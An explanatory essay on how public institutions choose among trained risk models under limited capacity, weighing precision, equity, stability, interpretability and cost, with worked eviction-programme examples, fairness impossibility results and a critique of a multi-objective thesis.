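# Choosing among trained models when an institution must serve several values

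## What is an institution choosing when it adopts a model?

Public agencies, hospitals and lenders rarely have the staff or money to deal with everyone who might need attention, so many use trained models to decide whom to help, inspect or investigate first. A trained model is a program fitted to records of past cases that makes predictions about new ones. The institution wants these predictions to be accurate, serve different groups of people equitably, stay reliable from one year to the next, make sense to the staff who act on them, and cost no more than it can pay. Few models are best on all of these criteria. One response is to train many candidate models, measure each on every criterion, and let the people responsible choose among them according to their own priorities.

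### From a score to a list

Training starts from past cases with recorded outcomes. Each record holds features, such as a person's age or the number of earlier contacts with the agency, and a label for whether the outcome occurred. A learning algorithm adjusts the model to make one number, the loss, as small as it can. The loss usually measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels.

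*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a free toolkit for auditing models, describes the next steps as much the same across public programmes. The model gives each new case a score between 0 and 1. The institution sorts the cases by score and acts on the top k, where k is the number it can handle, often after a member of staff has reviewed the list.

An institution's capacity determines k, the number of cases it can act on. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) describe work with Johnson County, Kansas, which could offer mental-health outreach to 500 people in a four-month window, and with El Salvador's education ministry, for which they identified the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador most at risk of dropping out. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance*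 (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prosecutor's office of the Mexican state of Zacatecas gets a new list of 300 open files every week, chosen because they look likely to be resolved within six months.

Any such list contains mistakes. A false positive is a case on the list that does not have the outcome sought, and a false negative is a case left off the list that does. How much each mistake matters depends on what the institution does to the people it picks. When the programme offers help, a false positive mostly wastes a place, while a false negative leaves somebody in need without support. When the programme investigates or punishes people, a false positive does more harm. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an automated system to pick housing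 benefit claims for review, and that two-thirds of the claims it marked as high risk over three years were legitimate. As a result, more than 200,000 people were investigated over legitimate claims.

A single programme can both help and punish. Saleiro and colleagues give housing inspections as an example of a punitive intervention, because a landlord may face fines and repair bills. Rodolfa and colleagues count inspections in San José, California, among their assistive programmes, because they protect tenants. Both descriptions are accurate, so which mistake looks worse depends on the stakeholder, meaning any person or body with a claim on how the model behaves.

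### One programme in numbers

Suppose a city wants to prevent evictions. It has 10,000 tenants in arrears, of whom 1,000 will lose their homes within a year unless somebody steps in. Ten caseworkers can each take on 20 tenants, so the city can help k = 200 of them. The north has 7,000 of the tenants, including 600 of those in need, and the south has the other 3,000, including 400 in need.

The caseworkers now pick 200 tenants by a rule of thumb, and 50 of them are in need. This is the baseline against which the city should judge any model. The city's analysts then train two candidates. Model 1's list has 120 tenants in need, 90 from the north and 30 from the south. Model 2's list has 110, with 66 from the north and 44 from the south.

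| Way of choosing 200 tenants | In need on the list | Precision at 200 | Recall | Recall, north | Recall, south | Recall ratio, south to north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (on average) | 20 | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Present practice | 50 | 25% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Model 1 | 120 | 60% | 12% | 15% | 7.5% | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 110 | 55% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 1.0 |

Precision at k is the share of the list that is truly in need: 120 out of 200 for Model 1. Recall is the share of all the people in need whom the list reaches, 120 out of 1,000. With k and the population fixed, either number gives the other, a point that Rodolfa and colleagues make in passing:

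recall = precision at k × k ÷ number in need = 0.60 × 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.12.

Even a perfect model, which would give all 200 places to people in need, would reach only 20 per cent of them, so 12 per cent is a better result than it sounds. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) state the general rule in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. When capacity is smaller than need, perfect prediction reaches a share of the people in need equal to capacity divided by need.

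The random draw is a much weaker test than the caseworker baseline. Its precision equals the base rate, the share of the whole population in need. Model 1's precision is six times that of the random draw and 2.4 times that of the caseworkers. Published evaluations do not always include the harder comparison. In Zacatecas, Sobrino and colleagues compared their models with a random choice of 300 files and with a ranking by how often similar files had closed in the past.

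The recall ratio divides recall in one group by recall in a reference group, here the north, so a value of 1 means parity. Under Model 1, a southern tenant in need is half as likely to get a place as a northern tenant in need. If Model 1's list holds 140 northerners and 60 southerners, it takes exactly 2 per cent of each group, so a simple head count would not reveal the disparity. It appears only when one accounts for need, which is higher in the south. The disparity also nearly vanishes if one compares false negative rates, the share of people in need whom the list misses. These are 92.5 per cent in the south and 85 per cent in the north, a ratio of about 1.09. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore prefer recall for small programmes, where almost everyone in need goes unserved whichever model is used.

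If the 200 places were fraud investigations, and tenants were classified as "in breach of the rules" rather than "in need", the city would have to look at Model 1's 80 false positives instead. Fifty of them are among the north's 6,400 innocent tenants and 30 are among the south's 2,600, so an innocent tenant in the south is about one and a half times as likely to be investigated as one in the north.

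The city can't choose between the models by arithmetic alone. Model 1 reaches ten more people in need overall, because Model 2 reaches 14 more in the south but 24 fewer in the north. Even Model 1 reaches more southern tenants than the caseworkers do now (30 against 20), although its recall ratio is worse. Each model is better on one measure, so both are undominated, in optimisation terms. The city could use a weighted sum of precision and parity to choose between them, but only after somebody had set the weights.

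### Five objectives and the people who press for them

An objective is one measurable thing that someone wants from a model. Precision is the most familiar of the five discussed here, and it is usually measured as precision at k when capacity is limited. Programme managers tend to press for it because it measures how much of their staff's effort goes to the right cases.

Equity across groups needs a fuller definition, because someone has to choose which groups and which error to compare. The natural measure is the recall ratio for a programme that helps people and a ratio of false positives for one that punishes them. Saleiro and colleagues let the user set a tolerance, such as the "80% rule", under which a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes. Model 1, with a recall ratio of 0.5, fails. Agencies also push for equity, though the people scored and their advocates can be expected to push hardest.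 El Salvador's ministry raised possible disparities by gender, by age relative to grade and between town and country before the analysts settled on over-age students, where the early gaps were large.

A model is stable over time if it keeps performing as it did when the institution chose it. Analysts measure stability by temporal validation, in which they train on earlier data, test on later data, and repeat this over several dates. Triage, an open-source toolkit for building risk models in public policy, includes a rule that picks the model whose results vary least across the test periods (Triage, *Selection Rules*). Suppose that Model 1's 60 per cent is the average of four successive years at 72, 64, 58 and 46 per cent, and that Model 2 scored 56, 55, 55 and 54. Model 1 has the higher average, but Model 2 did better in the latest year. Operational staff have to plan around such swings.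 *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team working with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office chose its model for a balance of performance and stability. The British housing benefit system is an example of what instability can look like in use. The Department for Work and Pensions justified the national launch with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount, but in the three years that followed, the proportion was about one in three, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

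Interpretability is the hardest of the five to quantify. It is how well the people who use a model, or who live with its results, can understand why a case received its score. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bridging the Gap* that researchers have proposed many methods for explaining predictions but disagree about what counts as an understandable explanation. An institution can use only simple kinds of model, or it can run a trial to see whether staff decide better with the explanation than without it. Frontline professionals have an interest in interpretability because they usually make the final decision. *Bridging the Gap* cites research in which opaque models made it harder for medical staff to use the predictions in diagnosis. People who want to contest a decision have at least as strong an interest in understanding it.

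The last value is cost, which covers building and running the model, collecting its data, training staff to use it, and paying for its mistakes. It is measured in money and working hours, and finance departments and taxpayers are the most likely to insist on considering it. Big Brother Watch put the cost of unnecessary housing benefit checks at about £4.4 million. The Zacatecas team aimed for low overhead from the start and left the prosecutors' existing procedures unchanged. Keeping costs low can also conflict with equity in ways that are easy to miss. *Bridging the Gap* takes an example from earlier research on the American tax authority, which spends less to audit people on low incomes than to audit the rich, and audits low earners disproportionately even though the rich misreport more.

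Money spent on a better model could also be spent on screening more people. *The Value of Prediction* compares these options using the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain in recall from a small increase in the share of people screened, divided by the gain from an equally small increase in the share of variation in outcomes that the model explains. An agency should expand screening when the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of better prediction, is below this ratio. In a simple statistical model, the ratio is at least 1 if predictions explain between 15 and 85 per cent of the variation and capacity does not exceed need. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern. For the city with 200 places and 1,000 tenants in need, an eleventh caseworker might well do more good than a more accurate model, depending on what each would cost.

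### The claim

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) turn this situation into a general thesis in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*. The paper, published in May 2026 by the school of government at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, sets out thirteen theses on the use of machine learning in institutions. They call machine learning "performative" because they judge a model by the effects of using it, and "materialist" because they hold that knowledge comes from acting in particular circumstances rather than from detached observation.

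According to the ninth thesis, almost any institutional problem has several objectives in practice, for two reasons. First, resources are finite, so the institution must choose a list length, k, and every k trades volume against quality. A list of 100 tenants would normally have higher precision than a list of 200 but reach fewer people. Second, institutions have several values, so even one with no hard cap on its resources would have to balance precision against equity, stability, interpretability and cost.

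De Unánue and Sobrino argue that a learning algorithm minimises one loss function and cannot optimise for all of an institution's values at once. They assign that work to what they call the data product, which is the model together with its data, its monitoring and retraining, and the people and institutions that act on its output. They propose training multiple models, evaluating them on multiple measures, and selecting "according to stakeholder priorities".

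Other theses divide the work between data scientists, who lay out the possibilities and the consequences of each, and stakeholders, who choose the objectives, the model and the ethical criteria, and revisit the choice as the model's use changes the world around it. The size of k is also a political decision. The chosen model has to be better than what the organisation does now, but it need not be perfect. De Unánue and Sobrino call this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. They add that many organisations resist writing down their present practice because it is often embarrassing once visible.

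De Unánue and Sobrino draw on the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, on Triage and on *Aequitas*, and present their theses as the philosophy already implicit in that practice. Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the data scientist Rayid Ghani conceived the summer fellowship in March 2013 to put trainee data scientists to work on problems brought by governments and charities, and 550 people applied for about three dozen places (Data Science for Social Good, 2013). The fellowship began at the University of Chicago, and Data Science for Social Good says a foundation now coordinates it with Carnegie Mellon University. The group of people behind this work is fairly small. Ghani is a co-author of *Aequitas* and of both studies led by Rodolfa, and De Unánue and Sobrino both worked on the Zacatecas system.

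They also limit the claim to models that inform decisions about people and institutions, in fields such as government, public health, criminal justice and logistics. It does not cover scientific uses such as predicting protein structures or classifying stars, where the prediction does not change the thing predicted. They accept that some problems have a single objective, such as a benchmark contest with no resource limit and one like-minded stakeholder, but consider these rare outside academic competitions. They also do not expect a model trained for one organisation to work in another without substantial rebuilding. They call the paper programmatic and say it still needs case studies and formal definitions of the baseline and of a sufficient improvement over it.

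## Why might a single loss function miss the model an institution wants?

De Unánue and Sobrino hold that an algorithm that minimises one loss function cannot serve all of an institution's values. Several arguments could support this. The usual loss averages errors over everybody, while the institution acts only on the k people ranked highest. Combining several objectives into one number requires weights, which nobody may be able to supply. A weighted sum also misses some good models whatever weights are used, and some measures of fairness conflict mathematically. De Unánue and Sobrino make a bolder claim too, that finite resources alone make any single number inadequate for the institution, even when it has only one value to serve.

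Most of these arguments count against the numbers people normally use, but they don't show that every possible number would be inadequate.

### An average over everybody

Most loss functions average the error over every case in the training data. The city in the eviction example will help 200 of its 10,000 tenants in arrears, so it hardly matters to the city whether a tenant near the bottom of the list scored 0.05 or 0.25, but the difference still affects the average. As a smaller example, suppose the city can help two of six tenants, three of whom are in need. Two models score the tenants, and the loss is the squared gap between the score and the truth (1 for a tenant in need, 0 for anyone else).

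| Tenant | In need? | Model 3: score | Model 3: loss | Model 4: score | Model 4: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| B | yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| C | yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| D | no | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | no | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| F | no | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | | 0.23 |

Model 3 has the lower average loss, but its two highest scores go to D and A, which wastes one of the two places on D. Model 4's two highest scores go to A and B, who are both in need. Model 3's average is lower because of its scores for E and F, who would not be visited under either model.

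Training on precision at k itself is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult because precision at k moves in jumps. A small change to a score has no effect until two cases swap places across the cut-off, and learning algorithms mostly work by following small improvements. In *Surrogate Functions for Maximizing Precision at the Top*, Kar, Narasimhan and Jain (2015) therefore look for surrogates, smoother functions that an algorithm can minimise in place of the real target. They knew of only one earlier surrogate for precision at k that was convex (bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the bottom), and they show that it can produce the wrong top k even when a perfect ranking exists. This failure occurs when there are more positive cases than places, as in most public programmes, because the surplus positives can mask negatives with high scores.

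Kar and colleagues offer three surrogate losses and prove that each leads to the best top k if the data meet a certain condition. The surrogate with the mildest condition requires only that some k positive cases can outscore every negative by a clear margin, but it is not convex and so is hard to minimise. The two convex surrogates need stronger conditions. One requires every positive case to outscore every negative, which is unlikely to hold in records of evictions or school dropout.

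A related approach trains the model on how good the decisions based on its predictions are. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), this approach cut regret, the shortfall from the best possible decision, from 0.425 to 0.163 on a budget allocation task, though with wide margins of error. It made almost no difference on an investment selection task (0.517 against 0.515). On a knapsack task, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a limited capacity, training on a mix of prediction loss and decision loss did better than training on either alone.

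The objection to average loss is sound, and the known fixes work only some of the time. But precision at k is also a single number. A city that cared only about precision at 200 could train many models on ordinary losses and keep the one that scored highest on later data. The objection is therefore a good reason to train many models, but not to judge them on many measures.

### Weights that nobody can state beforehand

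Suppose instead that the city cares about both precision and equity, and wants to combine them into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, the simplest kind of scalarisation, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, objects that the weights are ad hoc. People can easily say that accuracy matters more to them than a small model, but they would struggle to explain why the weights should be 0.8 and 0.2 rather than 0.67 and 0.33.

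Even exact weights cannot be interpreted without knowing the units of each measure. Models 1 and 2 from the eviction programme have precision of 0.60 and 0.55. An official says that precision matters four times as much as equity, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the analysts measure equity by the recall ratio (0.5 and 1.0), Model 2 wins by 0.64 to 0.58. If they measure it by recall in the south (0.075 and 0.11), Model 1 wins by 0.495 to 0.462. The official's stated priorities are the same in both cases, but the result changes with the choice of equity measure, which probably looked like a technicality.

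Once both models exist, the official can set the weights aside and ask whether reaching 14 more southern tenants in need is worth reaching 24 fewer northern ones. That question is still hard, but at least it is about people. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) argues that choosing weights is just as fraught, politically and ethically, as choosing directly among the undominated options. With a weighted sum, the official still has to make that judgement, but earlier and with less information. Freitas also objects on practical grounds that trying many sets of weights requires many training runs, each of which discards what the earlier ones found.

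This shows that the city shouldn't fix its weights before seeing some candidates, but not that it has no weights. If officials' choices after comparing the candidates always matched some set of weights, a single weighted score would describe their priorities, and analysts could use it next time. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) goes further, claiming that competing notions of equity "cannot be meaningfully represented by a single objective function" because improving one may worsen another. That doesn't follow, because people can weigh competing goods against each other. Rent and food compete for the same wages, and people still decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Ruling out a single function would require showing that no such rate of exchange exists, which depends on what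 people value rather than on how models are optimised.

### Models that a weighted sum never picks

The Carnegie Mellon University lecture also states the converse, that choosing any undominated option is equivalent to choosing weights. This is true only for some sets of candidates.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In Freitas's notation, fᵢ(C) is the value of objective i under model C, with higher values better, and C₁ dominates C₂ when fᵢ(C₁) ≥ fᵢ(C₂) for every i and fᵢ(C₁) > fᵢ(C₂) for at least one i. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front. Discarding the rest is uncontroversial as long as the list of objectives is complete.

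Suppose a second city also has 200 places but only 500 tenants in need, and 100 of them live in the district that every candidate model serves worst.

| Model | Precision | Recall in the worst-served district | In need on the list | Of these, from the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.74 | 0.10 | 148 | 10 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.12 | 140 | 12 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.20 | 120 | 20 |

All three are undominated, because precision falls from each row to the next while recall in the district rises. Let w be the weight on precision and 1 − w the weight on recall in the district. The weighted sums are

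P: 0.74w + 0.10(1 − w) = 0.10 + 0.64w
Q: 0.70w + 0.12(1 − w) = 0.12 + 0.58w
R: 0.60w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.40w

Q beats P only if 0.02 > 0.06w, so w must be below 1/3. Q beats R only if 0.18w > 0.08, so w must be above 4/9. No weight meets both conditions, so Q never wins. P wins when w is above 5/12, and R wins when it is below. At exactly 5/12, P and R tie at about 0.367, with Q close behind at 0.362.

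Moving from P to Q, the city reaches two more people in the district and eight fewer overall, or four fewer for each one gained in the district. Moving from Q to R, it reaches eight more in the district and 20 fewer overall, or two and a half fewer for each one gained. A weighted sum applies the same rate of exchange everywhere, so any weights that favor the first move also favor the second. No weighted sum therefore selects Q, which lies in a dent in the front.

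Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied simple linear networks that must predict several things at once but lack the capacity to do them all well. They proved that weighted sums in general miss part of the Pareto front, and that the missing part tends to contain the balanced compromises. In an experiment on predicting the forces in three joints of a robot arm, they tried 100,000 random sets of weights. The resulting models clustered around doing well on one or two joints, while two algorithms designed for multiple objectives found balanced models that the weighted sums had missed. The proofs cover only the narrowest network and the one just too narrow to fit every task. A network with enough capacity can fit every task at once, which removes the trade-off, at least on the training data. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge earlier experiments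 in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat the specialised algorithms, so how often this limitation matters to an institution in practice remains an open question.

This limitation is also specific to weighted sums. *Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) describes Tchebycheff scalarisation, another way to combine the objectives into one number, which can reach models in the dents. It takes the best value on each objective, here 0.74 and 0.20, and picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall from those values is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls are 0.10 for P, 0.08 for Q and 0.14 for R, so it picks Q. The resulting function has kinks that interfere with the usual training methods, but they don't matter when choosing among models that are already trained.

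### Drawing lots between P and R

A defender of the weighted sum could reply that the city shouldn't want Q, because a lottery between P and R does better. Suppose the city uses P with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4. Average precision is then 0.75 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.705, and average recall in the district is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.125. Both are higher than Q's. Hu and colleagues prove that, in general, if random mixtures of models are allowed, the new front has no dents and every point on it is the best for some set of weights. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) also uses randomised classifiers to get better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. The gain can be large. In an example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the only non-random rules that select both groups at equal rates are to accept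 everybody or to accept nobody, and each is wrong half the time. A randomised rule that also selects the groups at equal rates is wrong three times in eight.

Whether a lottery is acceptable to an institution depends partly on how often it draws. The Zacatecas prosecutors get a new list every week, and over a year the results of weekly draws would come close to the average. A city that draws once and keeps the winner for five years gets either P or R, never the average results of 0.705 and 0.125. If it draws P, the district is worse off than under Q for all five years.

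A single loss function may also miss what the institution owes the people affected. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries by drawing on the philosopher John Broome. He argues that when several people have a claim to something scarce, giving it to the person with the strongest claim overrides the other claims, while giving the others a chance of getting it provides what he calls "surrogate satisfaction". People with stronger claims should have better chances, but someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. Jain and colleagues add that scores are uncertain, so a fixed ranking commits the institution to the same mistakes about the same people, who may face similar rankings elsewhere.

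This is a good argument for some lotteries, but it doesn't quite support a draw between P and R, because a tenant who narrowly misses both lists would have no chance, however strong their claim. Broome's reasoning supports a weighted draw among the tenants themselves, which would have different precision and recall.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects objections to randomising. One is that errors fall on the unlucky rather than on those whose cases were truly uncertain. Another is that equalising error rates by making random mistakes about the better-served group harms that group and helps nobody. This second objection doesn't apply to the draw between P and R, which improves on Q for both the district and the city as a whole, but the objection about luck still does. Relying on luck seems tolerable when the draw decides who gets a caseworker's visit and the claims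 are close. It is much harder to accept for fraud investigations or detention, or wherever an institution has to justify each decision by the facts of the case. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) acknowledges that some applications need a classifier without any randomness, even if it is less accurate or mildly breaches the fairness constraint. For an institution in that position, Q is a serious option that a weighted sum will not select.

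### Fairness measures that cannot all be equal

COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true, and that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect label that is equally reliable for each must produce different error rates.

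The argument needs only counting. Take a group of n people, a share p of whom have the outcome. The number of true positives is recall × p × n. For each true positive there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false positives, by the definition of precision. Divide the false positives by the (1 − p) × n people who lack the outcome, and n cancels:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

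If a model has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates p, its false positive rates for them must differ, unless its precision is perfect or it finds no true positives. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. When precision and recall are equal, the false positive rate is proportional to p/(1 − p), which was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. The rate would therefore have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because recall was also higher for Black defendants.

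Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores before any cut-off is applied. They require that a score of 0.3 mean a 30 per cent chance of the outcome in each group (calibration), that people with the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people without it have the same average score, y, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so either their base rates are equal or x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

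*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) treats a fairness criterion as a comparison of some average between two groups. It proves that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite checklist of such criteria and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. The failed criterion may not matter, because a criterion here can be any difference in averages, including many that nobody would object to.

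Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely insist on exact equality, which makes the conflict less strict in practice. If false positive rates, false negative rates and precision may each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, they find many workable combinations as long as the groups' base rates are less than about 20 points apart. In their exact formula for a version that replaces precision with overall accuracy, the share of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can satisfy the constraints is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε², where γ is the tolerance and ε is the base-rate gap. For a tolerance of 0.05 and a gap of 0.20, the share is 75 per cent.

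Bell and colleagues also looked for suitable lists in real data. For Taiwanese loan customers compared by sex, lists of every length were suitable. For a Ukrainian language exam on which 4 per cent of female and 11 per cent of male students had the outcome, none was. They built the lists from the known outcomes, which shows that a fair list exists but not that a model could produce it. A tolerance in percentage points is also easy to meet when k is small. If the first city's 200 places were fraud investigations, Model 1's false positive rates in the north and the south would differ by less than half a percentage point, but their ratio of about one and a half would fail the 80% rule.

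Another option is to give up one of the demands. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration of the score but equal error rates only in the classification based on it, and achieves both on the COMPAS data. But Chouldechova's identity implies that the high-risk label must then be less reliable for one group than for the other. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. If that is right, a model does not need to satisfy all three demands to be fair.

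De Unánue and Sobrino cite the impossibility results as further evidence that institutional problems are "irreducibly multi-objective". This is odd evidence, because the theorems apply to every way of assigning scores, including human judgement. An institution that trains a thousand candidates and compares them on every measure faces the same limits as one that minimises a single loss. The theorems do show that somebody has to decide which inequality to accept, but a single constrained objective can then implement that decision.

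### Do finite resources defeat a single number?

With k and the population fixed, precision determines recall, as the eviction example showed, and Rodolfa and colleagues note that it determines accuracy too. Accuracy here is the share of all 10,000 tenants whom the list puts on the correct side. If m people on the first city's list are truly in need, accuracy is (8,800 + 2m)/10,000. Precision, recall and accuracy all rise with m and depend on nothing else, so they rank any set of models in the same order. De Unánue and Sobrino make the bolder claim that when resources are limited, "no single scalar metric" can show how well a system will perform in use. Taken literally, this is close to the opposite of the truth, because a firm limit on capacity makes these measures agree.

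Economists also have a standard treatment for choosing k, which may be what the claim is about, since a longer list reaches more people at lower precision. Suppose the city has agreed on the value V of what it achieves and has a budget B for the cost C. It then maximises V subject to C ≤ B, which still means maximising one number. A common method is to put a price λ on each pound and maximise V − λ(C − B), adjusting λ until spending just meets the budget. If every place costs the same and the aim is to reach as many people in need as possible, the solution to this constrained maximisation is to sort tenants by their probability of need and help the top k.

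The price λ is the extra value that one more pound would buy. Suppose a caseworker costs £40,000 a year and takes on 20 tenants, so each place costs £2,000. If tenants around the 200th position have a 40 per cent chance of being in need, reaching one more tenant in need costs about £5,000. A city that declines to hire an eleventh caseworker is acting as if that were too much, even if nobody has said so. The same idea applies over time. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), on spending a fixed budget across calls to language models, uses the "bid price" from revenue management, which is the opportunity cost of using capacity now instead of keeping it for later demand. A caseworker's place filled in January has a bid price because someone in greater need may turn up in March.

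Equity can also enter as a constraint. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* treats the problem as minimising error subject to limits on disparity. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) combines a budget with a minimum number of people whom a programme must cover, and finds that this minimum shifts the cut-off by different amounts for different people. Requiring a minimum number of southern tenants would likewise act as a bonus on every southern score, equal to the total score lost by raising that minimum by one tenant.

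Constraints can also select models that weighted sums miss. If the second city requires recall of at least 0.12 in the district and then maximises precision, it gets Q. No weight on recall would have led the city to Q, because replacing the constraint with a weight turns the problem back into a weighted sum. The weights implied by constraints work well when an institution adds or drops one place at a time, but they can fail when it has to choose among a few finished models.

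Scarcity can still cause problems for a single measure, for example when an agency doesn't know next year's budget and one model is better at k = 100 while another is better at k = 300. But an agency with an agreed utility can average it over the budgets it thinks likely. Each of these replies depends on having an agreed utility, and scarcity gives no reason to think that one is unavailable.

### What remains of the case

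The main reason to compare many models on many measures is therefore that the weights are hard to choose in advance. An institution usually cannot say beforehand how much precision it would give up for how much equity, and it may not know which measure of equity it means until it sees two models that differ. A constraint doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to decide to set the floor at 0.12 rather than 0.20. The gap between average loss and performance on the top k is a separate reason to train many candidates, and it applies even to an institution with a single aim. Weighted sums can also miss some models on the front, which is a reason to examine the whole front when the institution cannot use lotteries.

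None of this rules out a right set of weights that officials could discover by comparing cases, or that analysts could elicit from them with careful questions. The problem is irreducible, as De Unánue and Sobrino claim, only if for some pairs of models there is no correct rate at which to trade one value against another, and no theorem about loss functions can establish that.

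## Does a plurality of values rule out a single scale?

Philosophers have long argued over whether there is always a correct rate at which to trade one value against another. De Unánue and Sobrino need there to be no such rate for at least some pairs of models. The plurality of an institution's values does not establish this, because an institution can have many values, with no common unit for them, and still be able to rank every model it might adopt. A single scale fails only if some models cannot be ranked, which requires a further argument.

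### One value or several

Value monists hold that there is ultimately one value, such as happiness, and that other things matter only because they contribute to it. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values and that none reduces to the others. According to Blum, monism was the dominant view through the history of philosophy but has only a few defenders today.

An institution can have many objectives and only one basic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism about basic values from pluralism in everyday choices, which a monist can accept. A city that cared only about its residents' wellbeing could still track both precision and equity. Diminishing returns could explain its concern for the south if a caseworker's visit does more good where tenants have less other help.

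Pluralists reply that people who choose rightly may still reasonably regret what they gave up, which would be odd if the chosen option contained more of the same thing. If the city adopts Model 2, it reaches 24 fewer northern tenants in need, and what it does for 14 more southern tenants doesn't help those northern ones. The philosopher Thomas Hurka answers that a monist can regret this too. If one person is given ten units of pleasure when another could have been given five, the second person still has none. Regret therefore doesn't show which view is right.

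### From many values to unrankable options

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* contains one of the best-known modern defences of pluralism. Berlin held that people pursue many goals, that these are "in perpetual rivalry with one another", and that some of them have no common measure. He thought that putting every value on a single scale would turn moral decisions into calculations a slide rule could do.

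The claim that values are many does not imply that they have no common unit, and the lack of a common unit does not imply that some options cannot be ranked. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes these claims. Without a common unit, nobody can say that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure, but people may still be able to rank options. City officials could be sure that a list with 119 tenants in need and perfect parity is better than Model 1's list, with 120 and a recall ratio of 0.5, without knowing how many tenants parity is worth. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls the missing unit a "much over-hyped issue". Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them without a common unit.

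Chang recommends "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit and "incomparable" for options that cannot be ranked. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses both words for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. This is the case that threatens a single scale, and "incomparable" is the plainer word for it.

Any comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Chang notes that two careers may be incomparable for wellbeing but easy to rank for financial security. Similarly, Models 1 and 2 are easy to rank if the programme's purpose is to reach as many tenants in need as possible, but hard to rank if its purpose is to serve the whole city well.

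### What a single number needs

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for equally good ones. It can exist only if the ranking of options is complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so numbers cannot represent a ranking that lacks either property.

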